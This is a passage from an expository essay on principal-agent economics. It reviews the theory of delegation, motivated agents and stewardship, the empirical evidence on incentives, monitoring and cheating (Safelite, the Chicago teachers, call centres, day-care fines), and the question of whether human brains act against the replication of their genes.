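Halving the agent's bias quarters the loss because the model squares the bias to get the loss, which makes the principal averse to risk. If the loss rose in proportion to the bias, halving the bias would halve the loss, and the closer agent would still be better. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) found that surprisingly few results about delegation depend on risk aversion.

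However, choosing a closer agent does not always help. In the example from Section 4, the principal's ideal action is either 0.4 or 0.9, and the principal permits only those two. An agent with a bias of 0.2 makes the same choices as one with a bias of 0.1, so the principal gains nothing by finding the closer agent. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that the ally principle can fail for small changes in bias when the bias is intermediate and only a limited number of states are possible.

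Politicians also usually delegate to an institution whose members disagree, and *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* finds that this is enough to undercut the principle of choosing an agent who shares one's aims. For example, suppose an agency's policy ends up halfway between what its head wants and what its career staff want, and the staff have a bias of 0.2 relative to the minister. A head who agrees exactly with the minister produces a policy that is off by 0.1, while a head with a bias of −0.2 produces the policy the minister wants.

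### When a hostile agent works harder

A more surprising exception concerns agents who must investigate before they decide. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, Prendergast (2007) argues that bureaucrats should be biased, sometimes in favour of the people they deal with and sometimes against them. An earlier version of the paper (2004) models a principal who wants correct decisions and a bureaucrat who chooses how carefully to investigate each case.

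Suppose half of the taxpayers whose files an inspector reads have cheated. Being left alone is worth 10 to an honest taxpayer and 30 to a cheat. A careless inspector judges 60 percent of cases correctly and a diligent one 90 percent, so diligence changes the result in 30 percent of cases. In half of these, an honest taxpayer gains 10, and in the other half a cheat loses 30. On average, diligence leaves these taxpayers worse off by 3.

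If diligence also takes effort equivalent to a loss of 2 for the inspector, an inspector who doesn't care about taxpayers needs a reward of 2 to be diligent. One who feels taxpayers' losses as keenly as they do needs a reward of 5, to cover both the effort and the taxpayers' loss of 3. One who enjoys those losses to the same degree gains 3 from diligence, which outweighs the effort, and needs no reward. The tax authority therefore gets the most accurate decisions from an inspector who is hostile to taxpayers, even though the authority itself is not.

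Complaints strengthen this effect. Without appeals, drivers on average might have no stake in how careful the police are, because a speeding fine of 100 hurts innocent and guilty drivers equally. But innocent drivers appeal wrongful fines, while guilty drivers who escape a fine don't complain. If appeals overturn half of the wrongful fines, carelessness costs innocent drivers less than it saves guilty ones, so drivers as a group prefer careless officers. The police should again hire people who don't sympathise with drivers.

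Doctors are different, because few patients want heart surgery they don't need. An accurate diagnosis benefits the patient, so a doctor who cares about patients will take more trouble over it.

The result for inspectors depends on the authority seeing all the evidence the inspector finds. Under that condition, hostility affects how hard the inspector looks but not what the inspector recommends. A hostile inspector who could suppress evidence of innocence would be dangerous.

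The 2004 version cites studies that fit this pattern. In a 1964 survey, 83 percent of social workers considered service to clients important, while only 9 percent gave similar importance to taxpayers or the general public. Researchers have described police officers as suspicious and isolated from the public. These studies show that attitudes differ between jobs, but not that the differences improve decisions. The job may also have produced the attitudes.

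### Matching agents to missions

Many people care about what their employer does. Nurses want patients to recover, and some teachers want to teach in a religious school. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, call such a purpose a mission and ask how it changes the contract.

In their model, the agent's effort determines the probability of success, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. As in the project example in section 1, the agent has no wealth. Let success be worth *V* to the principal and *M* to the agent, apart from any pay. An agent who receives a bonus works as though success were worth *M* plus the bonus. If the agent has no attractive alternative, the best bonus is

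(*V* − *M*)/2,

or zero if the agent cares about success at least as much as the principal does.

For example, suppose success is worth 400 to the principal, and a probability of success of *e* costs the agent 500*e*² in effort.

| Value of success to the agent | Best bonus | Chance of success | What the principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| 200 | 100 | 30% | 90 |
| 400 | 0 | 40% | 160 |

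The committed agent is twice as likely to succeed as the indifferent one and receives no bonus, but the principal still doesn't reach the first best. If the principal could enforce effort directly, it and the committed agent would agree on an 80 percent chance of success, because success is worth 800 to them together.

A researcher who compared these three organisations would find that agents worked least hard in the ones with the largest bonuses. Besley and Ghatak stress that this pattern is purely an effect of selection. Each of the three agents in the model would work harder for a larger bonus, but principals offer large bonuses where agents care least.

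The principal may have to pay a bonus again if other employers compete for the agent. The committed agent in the table gets 80 from the job, counting the satisfaction of success and subtracting the effort. If a business offered the equivalent of 125, the principal would have to pay a bonus of 100 to keep the agent. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why American nonprofit hospitals, which use performance bonuses for managers less than commercial hospitals do, tied managers' pay more closely to economic performance as competition grew.

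When no available agent fully shares the principal's aim, the principal can move the mission towards what the agent wants. Suppose a school's governors want a fully secular curriculum, at 0 on a scale, and a teacher wants a fully religious one, at 1. Each loses half the square of the distance between the curriculum and their ideal. If the governors impose their own ideal, the combined loss is 0.5. A curriculum at 0.5 reduces it to 0.25. In Besley and Ghatak's model, this compromise is also best for the governors, because the teacher works harder. A teacher who shared the governors' ideal would reduce the combined loss to zero.

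Besley and Ghatak therefore expect schools to do better when they can choose different missions and compete for teachers who believe in them. They concede that this may be too optimistic, since such schools could divide society along religious or political lines.

Matching also makes an organisation harder to change. Suppose a reform would raise the value of success to the principal from 400 to 450, but reduce its value to the agent from 200 to 120. The principal would keep about 81 instead of 90, so it would reject the reform despite valuing success more under it. In a government department, an election can replace the principal overnight. Staff who believed in the old mission then lose motivation, and performance may fall until people who believe in the new one replace them.

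### Telling sincere applicants from impostors

Besley and Ghatak assume that the principal can tell who cares about the mission. In practice, any applicant can claim to care in an interview, so the principal needs to offer terms that only sincere applicants will accept, which economists call screening.

Low pay is the simplest screen. Suppose two applicants could each earn 100 elsewhere. One would get satisfaction worth 30 from working for a charity, and the other would get none. If the charity pays between 70 and 100, only the sincere applicant accepts. If it pays 110, both accept, and the charity can't tell them apart. This conflicts with the advice in section 4 to pay agents so well that they fear losing their jobs.

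Low pay stops keeping impostors out if they can profit from the post in other ways. Suppose an insincere employee could steal 40 a year from the charity. The impostor would accept any pay above 60, while the sincere applicant still needs 70. Any wage high enough to attract the sincere applicant would also attract the impostor, and a wage of 65 would attract only the impostor. If audits reduced the possible theft to 10, a wage of 80 would attract only the sincere applicant. A principal who wants to rely on agents' motives may therefore need some control to find out what those motives are.

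People can also want a job because they oppose its purpose. In the 2004 version of Prendergast's paper, applicants know their own sympathies but the employer does not. Suppose the officers most hostile to claimants would check claims most carefully at a benefits office. They apply because they want to catch undeserving claims. The people most sympathetic to claimants also apply, because they can let more claims through by checking less carefully than someone else would. People with moderate views don't care enough to take the job at the pay on offer, so the office gets its best and worst candidates.

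This split occurs only when workers feel strongly about the work and have enough discretion to act on those feelings, so Prendergast doesn't expect it at an office that just stamps driving licences. Higher pay attracts the moderates again, and at a high enough wage everyone applies. But a pay rise can reduce average effort if it attracts more careless applicants than careful ones.

### Making an employee an insider

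Selecting the right people matters less if the organisation can change them after they join. *Identity and the Economics of Organizations* (2005), by George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, proposes a way to model this. In the model, employees think of themselves as insiders or outsiders, and each category has an ideal of how hard to work. Insiders lose some self-respect if they fall short of their ideal, so they need less money to make the effort.

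If shirking would make an agent lose even a little self-respect, the bonus it needs can be much smaller. In the project example in section 1, the agent needed a bonus of 50 to work, which gave it a rent of 20. If shirking also meant a loss of self-respect worth 10 to the agent, a bonus of 25 would be enough. The agent's expected pay would then be 20, which just covers its effort, and the principal would keep 140, as in the first best. The principal would also gain from running the project worth 90, which it had left idle.

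Akerlof and Kranton give the example of West Point, the American military academy, which tries to change what its cadets want in four years. On the first day, it cuts their hair and takes away their civilian clothes. Such training is expensive and is worth the money only if the people stay. Akerlof and Kranton also warn that strict supervision can make employees see themselves as outsiders, and the organisation then has to pay them more for the effort they used to make out of pride.

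### Stewards and trust

Psychologists and sociologists of management have argued more broadly that some managers don't put their own interests first. *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson, 1997) calls such managers stewards. A steward's motives align with the principal's objectives, so the principal should give the steward room to act.

In their account, whether a manager acts as a steward depends on the manager's psychology and on the situation, including how the principal behaves. Both sides limit their losses if they expect opportunism, but potential performance is highest when both choose stewardship. An opportunist will exploit a principal who trusts them, and a steward under close control will feel betrayed.

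Agency and stewardship theorists disagree about whether a chief executive should also chair the board. Agency theorists want someone else in the chair to watch the executive, while stewardship theorists think one leader with clear authority serves shareholders better. An early test, *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory* (Donaldson and Davis, 1991), failed to support the agency view and gave some support to the stewardship view. But such comparisons are hard to interpret, because a board may give both posts to an executive who has already done well. *Coexisting Agency and Stewardship Governance in Family Firms* (2017) reports that research on family firms has found support for both views.

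A steward who would have worked hard anyway could simply ignore a supervisor, so why control might do harm needs explaining. One possible explanation is that some agents work hard in return for being trusted. Suppose a principal can force every agent to supply 10 units of effort. Without control, some agents would reciprocate by supplying 30, and the rest would supply nothing. If control removes the first group's reason to reciprocate, they too supply only 10. Trust then produces more total effort than control whenever more than a third of agents would reciprocate.

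Control can also reveal what the principal thinks of its staff. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and only its managers know what most of them are like. Committed employees always supply 20 units of effort, selfish ones supply as little as they can, and followers supply 20 only if they think they work in a good firm. Supervision forces everyone to supply at least 10.

| Kind of firm | Committed | Followers | Selfish | Total effort if trusted | Total effort if supervised |
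|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1,600 | 1,500 |
| Bad | 20 | 30 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Only the bad firm gains from supervision, so followers can take supervision as a sign that they are in a bad firm. If the good firm introduced it, the 20 selfish employees would supply 200 more units between them, but the 30 followers would supply 300 fewer, so supervision would harm the firm even if it cost nothing to run. If the followers already knew what kind of firm they worked in, supervision would raise the good firm's total to 1,800.

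Stewards can also become less committed after the principal has chosen them. A summary of research by the Journal of Management Studies describes stewardship as fragile, with some employees gradually withdrawing from it. The researchers propose that people are more likely to persist if their supervisors admire such conduct and give them status for it. *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak, 2016), a set of slides on a later model, treats the mix of motivated and selfish workers as changing through socialisation. Workers in this model produce in pairs and achieve nothing unless both make an effort, so a motivated worker's effort is wasted if the other worker is idle.

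The principal may also drift from the shared aim. A charity's founder could recruit people at low pay for a cause and then pursue a more profitable one. Besley and Ghatak (2005) suggest this is a reason to have trustees who guard the mission. Lehrer and Segal (2020) argue in *The stewardship organization* that stating a mission is not enough and that leaders have to manage drift from it.

Finding and keeping stewards also takes money and time. *A Stewardship Cost perspective on the Governance of Delegation Relationships* (Krzemniska and Zeyen, 2016) studies social franchising, in which a nonprofit lets other organisations copy its programme. It lists slower growth, less standardisation, and higher selection and management costs among the drawbacks of relying on stewards. For example, a charity that could open ten branches this year might open only three if it insisted on leaders it trusted.

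### Ghoshal's charge against agency theory

The management scholar Sumantra Ghoshal thought economists had helped create the conduct they warned about. In *Bad Management Theories Are Destroying Good Management Practices* (2005), he pointed out that a false theory about managers, unlike one about planets, can change how its subjects behave. By teaching students to expect opportunism, business schools had, in his view, freed them from a sense of moral responsibility and encouraged them to build organisations on distrust.

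The example of the two firms shows how such a belief could appear to confirm itself. Suppose a new manager arrives at the good firm, assumes that half of any workforce is selfish, and introduces supervision. The followers conclude that they are in a bad firm and cut their effort. Now 50 of the 100 employees do no more than the minimum, as the manager expected, although only 20 are selfish.

Ghoshal describes how this could happen but does not measure how often it does. Students who choose to study business may already differ from other students, so a difference in their attitudes wouldn't show that the teaching caused it. Adam Smith also complained of negligent directors two centuries before anyone taught agency theory. Jensen and Meckling claimed only that agents will not always act in the principal's interest, so many agents could still do so. Ghoshal's criticism is strongest against managers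 who assume that everyone who works for them will act against their interests.

### Where the predictions differ

Mission matching is compatible with contract theory, since Besley and Ghatak use the usual tools and add only the assumption that agents care about the work. Theories of trust depart further from it. They suggest that a principal may do better to refuse free evidence about the agent's effort if collecting it would reveal suspicion to the agent, whereas under the informativeness principle in section 3 such evidence is always worth having.

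The views also differ on pay. A pay rise that makes each agent keener to keep the job can lower the average quality of recruits if the principal can't see applicants' motives.

The difference is clearest when an agent is about to retire, because the threat of dismissal is then barely a deterrent. An agent who shares the principal's aim, or would be ashamed to steal, should behave much the same in the last year of the job as in the first. A principal could learn more about its agents from that last year than from all the earlier ones, but by then it would be too late to choose different agents.

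## Whether rewards and supervision reduce self-serving conduct

Contract theorists expect paying for results to make agents serve their principals better, and advocates of control expect checks and penalties to do so. Stewardship theorists warn that both approaches can worsen the conduct of agents who would have behaved well anyway. The most useful studies compare similar agents, or the same agents, under different rewards or supervision. Comparing firms that pay bonuses with firms that do not can't settle the dispute, because employers may offer the largest bonuses where agents care least.

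### How estate agents sell their own homes

An estate agent earns a small share of the price when selling a client's house but keeps nearly all of it when selling their own. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, used this difference to test whether agents serve themselves. In nearly 100,000 home sales near Chicago, agents' own homes sold for 3.7 percent more than other houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after allowing for recorded differences between the houses.

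A typical commission gives a seller's agent little reason to wait for a better offer. Suppose the client pays 6 percent, and the agent keeps a quarter of that after the buyer's agent and the two firms have taken their shares. On a house that sells for 300,000, the agent earns 4,500. A price 3.7 percent higher would add 10,434 to what the client receives but only 166.50 to what the agent earns. If getting that price takes another 9.5 days of viewings and advertisements, at a cost to the agent of 380, the agent does better by recommending the first offer, even though the client would lose over 10,000 by accepting it.

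A steeper commission would change the agent's advice. If the client paid 10 percent of everything above 255,000 instead, the agent would still earn 4,500 from a sale at 300,000, but would earn another 1,110 at the higher price and so would wait. The agent would also bear more risk, because a sale at 280,000 would bring in only 2,500, compared with 4,200 under the ordinary commission.

Levitt and Syverson did not run an experiment, so the houses and their sellers may have differed in other ways. Agents may look after their homes better than a listing shows, or be more patient than clients who have to move by a certain date. However, the gap was larger where agents had a bigger information advantage, and neither upkeep nor patience would obviously explain that.

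Other researchers, using more than 300,000 listings, found that agents' own houses sold for about 4.5 percent more but no faster. The evidence that agents get higher prices for their own houses is therefore stronger than the evidence that they hurry their clients. Neither analysis tested a remedy, such as changing the commission to see whether agents' advice improved.

### Piece rates at a windscreen company

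Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite, an American company that replaces broken windscreens. In 1994 and 1995, Safelite moved its fitters from hourly wages to piece rates, based on the number of windscreens they installed. Lazear followed about 3,000 fitters over 19 months. Output per worker rose by 44 percent, and profits also rose.

Only part of the increase came from people working harder. MIT Sloan's *Safelight Autoglass*, a set of teaching slides on the case, attributes a gain of about 20 percent to higher output from the same workers and another 20 percent to attracting better ones. These rounded figures fit Lazear's total, because two successive increases of 20 percent make 44 percent.

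Piece rates attract better workers because they pay fast ones more. Under hourly pay, a fitter who installs four windscreens a day and one who installs two might both earn 100 a day. At 35 per windscreen, the fast fitter would earn 140 and the slow one 70. Safelite kept a guaranteed minimum wage, which protected slow fitters from such a fall, but fast ones had a new reason to join and stay. An employer that could not change its workforce should expect a gain nearer 20 percent than 44.

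Lazear reports in his working paper that about half of the productivity increase specific to each worker went into higher wages. If a fitter's output rises by 20 percent and his pay by 10 percent, the labour cost of each windscreen falls by about 8 percent.

Safelite did not assign fitters to the two pay systems at random, so other changes at the company could have contributed. An experiment at a tree-planting firm avoids much of this problem, because the same people worked under both piece rates and fixed wages. They planted about 20 percent more under piece rates, but the experiment involved only a few workers.

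Piece rates give installers a reason to rush. To prevent this, Safelite made them repair their faulty work at their own expense, according to Living Economics, a teaching website. Faults were easy to detect, and a computer system traced each job to the installer who did it. If rushing earns an installer an extra 20 a day but causes a repair costing him 60 every other day, he loses 10 a day overall.

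Many jobs lack such records. Helper, Kleiner and Wang report that piece rates have declined in manufacturing in recent decades, so Safelite's success may not be easy to repeat. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), who combined four decades of research on motivation, found that incentives predicted the quantity of work better than its quality, and that interest in the work itself predicted quality better than incentives did.

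The Safelite evidence counts against the broad claim that paying people for results destroys their will to work. It shows much less about harmful conduct, because the fitters could rarely profit from damage without paying for the repair.

### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

In 1996, Chicago's public schools began to attach serious consequences to test scores. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. If it did not improve, the authorities could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. Pupils in certain grades also had to reach minimum scores in reading and mathematics to move up a year.

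Teachers can raise test scores by teaching more effectively or by changing students' answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for evidence of such changes in the test records of more than 35,000 classrooms. They combined two signs of cheating because either alone can have an innocent explanation.

Their first sign is a large rise in scores that disappears the next year. They ranked each class's average gain against those of other classes and calculated

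(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

A rank of 0.95 means that the class made a larger gain than 95 percent of the others. A class with an average gain in both years scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores about 1.71. If it ranks at 0.95 and then makes an average gain the next year, as it might after a year with an excellent teacher, it scores only about 1.15.

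The second sign is a suspicious pattern of answers, such as identical blocks of answers or pupils getting hard questions right but easy ones wrong. The two signs seldom occur together in ordinary classes, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how many classes would show both by chance and treated the excess as evidence of cheating. They concluded that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year.

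Jacob and Levitt checked their method in 2002, when the school system retested more than 100 classrooms under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. They had chosen most of the classrooms based on earlier answer patterns and score gains. The table shows gains since the previous year, in the test's standard units.

| Classrooms | Reading gain, first test | Reading gain, retest | Maths gain, first test | Maths gain, retest |
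|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspected of cheating to hide poor teaching | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | not retested | 16.9 | not retested |

The most suspicious classes lost more than half of their reading gain within a few weeks. Classes with large gains but normal answers kept nearly all of theirs, so the method was probably not just finding good teachers. A randomly chosen group also kept most of its gain, which fell from 14.5 to 12.2.

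The new policies increased cheating where they put schools under the most pressure. Using their strictest definition, Jacob and Levitt classed 1.1 percent of classrooms as cheating on any one test. In classes whose earlier results were one standard deviation below average, probation raised this rate by 0.43 percentage points and the new promotion rules raised it by about 0.65. Together, the two policies would roughly double the rate in such a class. Classes with strong earlier results showed no significant change.

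This happened even though no elementary school on probation lost its staff during those years. The threat alone changed some teachers' conduct, but in a way the authorities did not want.

The policies covered the whole city, so Jacob and Levitt had no randomly chosen group of exempt schools for comparison. They also could not tell whether a teacher, a principal or a test coordinator had altered the answers. Their figures don't show that the policies did more harm than good, since several studies they cite suggest that such policies can raise achievement.

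Performance pay can also turn agents against each other. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes a field experiment with more than 80 call-centre workers and over 6,500 calls to donors. Paying workers based on their performance relative to colleagues raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also caused considerable cheating and sabotage. Fitters at Safelite, by contrast, did not gain from spoiling each other's work.

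### Checks that deter

A principal can make it harder to cheat without reducing the reward. In the Chicago data, teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65 percent less likely in classrooms with pupils from more than one grade, probably because their teachers had to deal with two test forms and two answer keys. These are comparisons between classrooms, but they suggest that having someone else give the exam could reduce cheating.

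Prevention matters because modest cheating is hard to detect afterwards. Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets to test their detection method. When they simulated a teacher correcting three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, the method detected the cheating only 4 percent of the time. Under the dismissal condition in section 4, a 4 percent chance of discovery would deter a teacher only if the job were worth 25 times the gain from cheating.

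Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor tested supervision more directly in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002). They worked with a company whose 16 call centres raised money for nonprofits. Employees earned more when they reported more pledges, so they could profit by reporting pledges that nobody had made. The company called some of the supposed donors to check.

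The experiment varied how many false claims the company reported back to each centre, which changed how closely the company seemed to be watching. The company also made extra calls without telling the employees, so the researchers could measure how many claims were false even where supervision seemed lax. Without the extra calls, a centre with fewer checks might have looked more honest only because the company found fewer of its false claims.

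A significant fraction of employees made more false claims when supervision seemed weaker, as the control view predicts, but many others did not. Employees who felt the company treated them badly were more inclined to exploit lax supervision.

This result partly supports both sides, because checks restrained some employees while others behaved well without them. Suppose a centre has 100 employees, of whom 20 are opportunists who each gain 100 a week from false claims and 80 never make any. Checks that deter all 20 save the company 2,000 a week, so they are worth up to that amount even if they have no effect on the other 80. But if the checks led each of those 80 to do work worth 25 less a week, the loss would cancel the saving.

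Nagin and his colleagues studied one kind of misconduct at one company. They did not randomly assign how employees felt about their treatment, and people who dislike their employer may differ in other ways. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that kinder management would make opportunistic employees behave honestly.

Evidence from more workplaces is less encouraging about supervision. In a meta-analysis of electronic performance monitoring, Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers. The average correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01, effectively zero. The correlation with stress was 0.11, so monitored workers were slightly more stressed on average.

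Such an average can hide gains in some workplaces and losses in others. It also covers performance in general, while the call-centre experiment measured a specific kind of dishonesty. A firm might reasonably check for false claims even if constantly monitoring keystrokes would not raise its output.

### Minimum contributions and distrust

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) provides the strongest laboratory evidence that control can backfire. In their game, an agent receives 120 points and decides how many to give to the principal, who receives two points for each one given. The principal can require a minimum contribution or leave the amount entirely to the agent.

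An entirely selfish agent gives nothing if the principal requires no minimum and exactly the minimum if the principal requires one, so a principal facing only selfish agents should always require a minimum. Falk and Kosfeld tested minimums of 5, 10 and 20, with about 70 pairs of participants for each. The agents said what they would give with and without the minimum before they learned which the principal had chosen.

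| Minimum the principal could require | Average given when free | Average given under the minimum | Principal receives when agent is free | Principal receives under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 53.4 | 50.8 |

The lowest minimum did the most damage because it showed distrust but forced selfish agents to give very little. A minimum of 20 forced every agent to give most of what the average agent gave voluntarily, so the principal lost little by imposing it.

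These averages combine agents who gave more when controlled with agents who gave less. Suppose that, with a minimum of 10, three in ten agents gave nothing when uncontrolled and 10 when controlled. The others must then have reduced their average contribution from about 33 to about 21. The principal would gain 20 from each selfish agent and lose about 24 from each of the others. In this example, control would benefit the principal if more than about 55 percent of agents were selfish.

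Three later replications of the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, with 364 new participants, found smaller effects. They largely confirmed that some agents give less when the principal controls them, but the reduction was usually too small to make control ineffective. The replications used different groups of students, and the participants' backgrounds varied, so the size of the original effect may depend on who takes part.

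The same researchers also asked participants how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces. Their answers were similar to those in Falk and Kosfeld's original questionnaire, but their behaviour in the game differed from that in the original experiment. People may therefore predict a stronger reaction to control than they show when their own money is at stake. A company that relies on a staff survey could overestimate the harm from a new rule.

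The effect of a minimum also depends on how it is set and whom it binds. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider (2012) found that a minimum both parties agreed to often did not reduce effort. In a later experiment with informal agreements, they reproduced the harm from a minimum imposed on the agent, but the harm disappeared when the minimum bound both sides. This fits the idea that agents react to what a rule implies about them, since a rule that binds both sides doesn't single out the agent as untrustworthy.

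A good relationship can make agents react worse to control. In another experiment, some participants first worked in pairs on a task that required coordination, while others worked alone. Agents who had worked in pairs then gave more than the others, but cut their contributions substantially when the principal imposed a minimum. An organisation that has spent years making employees feel like insiders may therefore have more to lose from a clumsy rule than one whose staff already expect supervision.

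All these games leave out much of what makes control useful at work. The participants were mostly strangers playing for small sums, and the agent could not steal, lose a job or build a reputation. Unlike a minimum contribution, which limits what the agent can do, an audit may reveal misconduct that the principal would otherwise never discover.

### A fine for late parents

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a similarly surprising result outside the laboratory in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. Like employees, parents can put their own convenience ahead of an obligation.

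The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3 at the time, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four made no change. Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

A fine for late pickup can make parents late more often if paying it relieves their guilt. Suppose an extra half-hour is worth 15 shekels to a parent, but the guilt of keeping a teacher waiting is as bad as losing 20. Without a fine, the parent arrives on time. If the fine is 10 shekels and paying it removes the guilt, the parent comes late, because the half-hour is worth more than the fine. A fine of 30 would make the parent punctual again, even without guilt, because it exceeds the value of the half-hour.

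Gneezy and Rustichini also discuss an explanation based only on self-interest. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and they might have feared that the centre would refuse to keep their child. They learned from the fine that the owner would tolerate lateness for 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine was removed.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the fine replaced a moral duty with a purchase, the centre might need to rebuild the sense of obligation. If it revealed that the punishment was mild, a believable threat of a severe one would be enough. The original experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict that lateness will rise after a small fine is introduced and stay high after it is removed.

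The experiment also tested only one fine amount, at six centres in a single city. The fine for one late arrival was less than 1 percent of the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. The result gives good reason to doubt that small penalties deter conduct people already regard as wrong, but it does not show that larger penalties fail.

### An experiment to separate the two views

Rewards and supervision worked when they suited the job. Piece rates raised output at Safelite, where the company could count the work and trace each fault. Checks reduced false claims in call centres, where a phone call could expose a lie. High stakes without secure exams encouraged cheating in Chicago's weakest classrooms. The laboratory evidence for trusting agents is strongest when they would have contributed a good deal freely and the principal's rule demanded very little effort.

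These results don't show how often employees' resentment of supervision offsets its benefits. Falk and Kosfeld measured such a reaction, but only in a short game. Nagin and his colleagues observed real employees, but did not vary whether supervision seemed to express a manager's distrust. A better test would vary this among real employees and measure their reaction.

A company with many branches could privately ask each manager whether to introduce random checks, then divide the branches whose managers said yes into three groups by lottery. In the first group, the manager would introduce the checks and tell the staff that this was the manager's decision. In the second, head office would introduce the same checks and explain that it had chosen the branch by lottery. The third would have no new checks.

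It is important to restrict the test to managers who want checks. If the company compared managers who chose checks with those who did not, it might find more dishonesty among the first group's staff because they were already dishonest.

The company would also need to measure conduct without relying on the new checks. It could contact a hidden random sample of customers in every branch, as the call-centre researchers did with supposed donors. It should also examine duties the checks don't cover, such as giving customers honest advice when a sale is unlikely.

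If checks work only by making misconduct riskier, they should reduce false claims equally whether they were ordered by the employee's own manager or assigned by lottery. If employees resent being distrusted, they should behave worse when their manager ordered the checks, and the difference should be largest among those who previously behaved well.

Neglect of the unchecked duties would help to distinguish resentment from the multitask problem in section 3. The multitask problem should arise under both kinds of checks, so extra neglect under the manager's checks would suggest resentment.

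The company should track existing employees separately from new recruits, since Safelite's results show how much a change in terms can alter who joins and who stays. It should track both groups for at least a year, because employees who are offended by a check in the first month may stop noticing it by the sixth, or honest employees may slowly leave.

Such an experiment would have to be large because serious misconduct is fairly rare. If the share of employees making false claims fell from 6 percent to 4 percent, the experiment would need about 1,900 employees in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 percent significance level. Even Safelite's 3,000 fitters would have been too few, and the experiment would need more people if employees in the same branch tended to behave alike.

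## Whether brains act against gene replication

Employers can learn about their staff by experiment, but nobody can rerun human evolution. People who agree on most of the facts about contraception, overeating and small families therefore still disagree about what those facts show. Some think the brain is an agent that no longer serves the genes that built it. Others think it still follows tendencies that evolved in a different environment and don't suit the present one. A third group thinks the brain still promotes the replication of its genes fairly well, and a fourth denies that genes can be a principal at all.

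### Rebellion

Dawkins wrote in *The Selfish Gene*, "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." He considered contraception a small, everyday rebellion because it lets couples enjoy sex without conceiving.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich developed the idea in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). In his terms, genes keep some behaviour, such as recoiling from a snake, on a short leash. They leave other behaviour on a long leash, where the brain has general goals and works out how to reach them. These goals can also lead to behaviour that does not help the genes replicate.

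People can also judge their own wants, which most animals probably can't. A smoker can crave a cigarette and wish they didn't. Stanovich thinks people should put their interests as whole persons ahead of gene replication when the two conflict. He also warns that ideas picked up from others can exploit a person much as genes can, as when a cult persuades a member to give up everything.

One difficulty is that people can rebel against their genes only with inherited desires and abilities. Someone who forgoes children for a career in law may be acting on a desire for status, which selection presumably favoured because status used to bring food and mates. In that case, one inherited desire has outweighed another. Stanovich can fairly answer that the origin of a desire doesn't settle whether it serves the genes or the person today, but childlessness alone is still poor evidence of rebellion. People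 who feel a strong pull towards having children, think about it and decide against it would be much better evidence.

### Old instructions in a new setting

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. An animal acts on it when the right cues appear, even if doing so no longer helps. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown and shiny like the females. The beetles were wasting chances to reproduce, but few people would say they were rebelling against their genes.

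Overeating fits the same description. A strong liking for sugar and fat helped people who rarely had enough of either, and people still have it now that sweets are cheap. The World Health Organization estimates that one in eight people had obesity in 2022. Many of them would like to eat less, so if anything their inherited wants are overriding their considered aims, rather than the reverse.

Drug use is slightly harder to explain. Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge argued in 1997 that purified drugs, and direct methods of taking them such as injection, trigger the brain's signals of benefit without providing any benefit. But Roger Sullivan, Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein pointed out in 2008 that nicotine and several other plant drugs evolved as poisons that deter animals from eating the plant. Human ancestors were exposed to such poisons for a very long time, so they should have evolved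 to dislike them. Mismatch therefore explains the appeal of injected heroin better than why anyone first enjoyed tobacco.

In the simplest version of this view, modern contraception causes low fertility. Ancestors who wanted sex and cared for the resulting babies left descendants, so selection did not have to favor a desire for a specific number of children. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this among the hypotheses that treat low fertility as a failure of adaptation.

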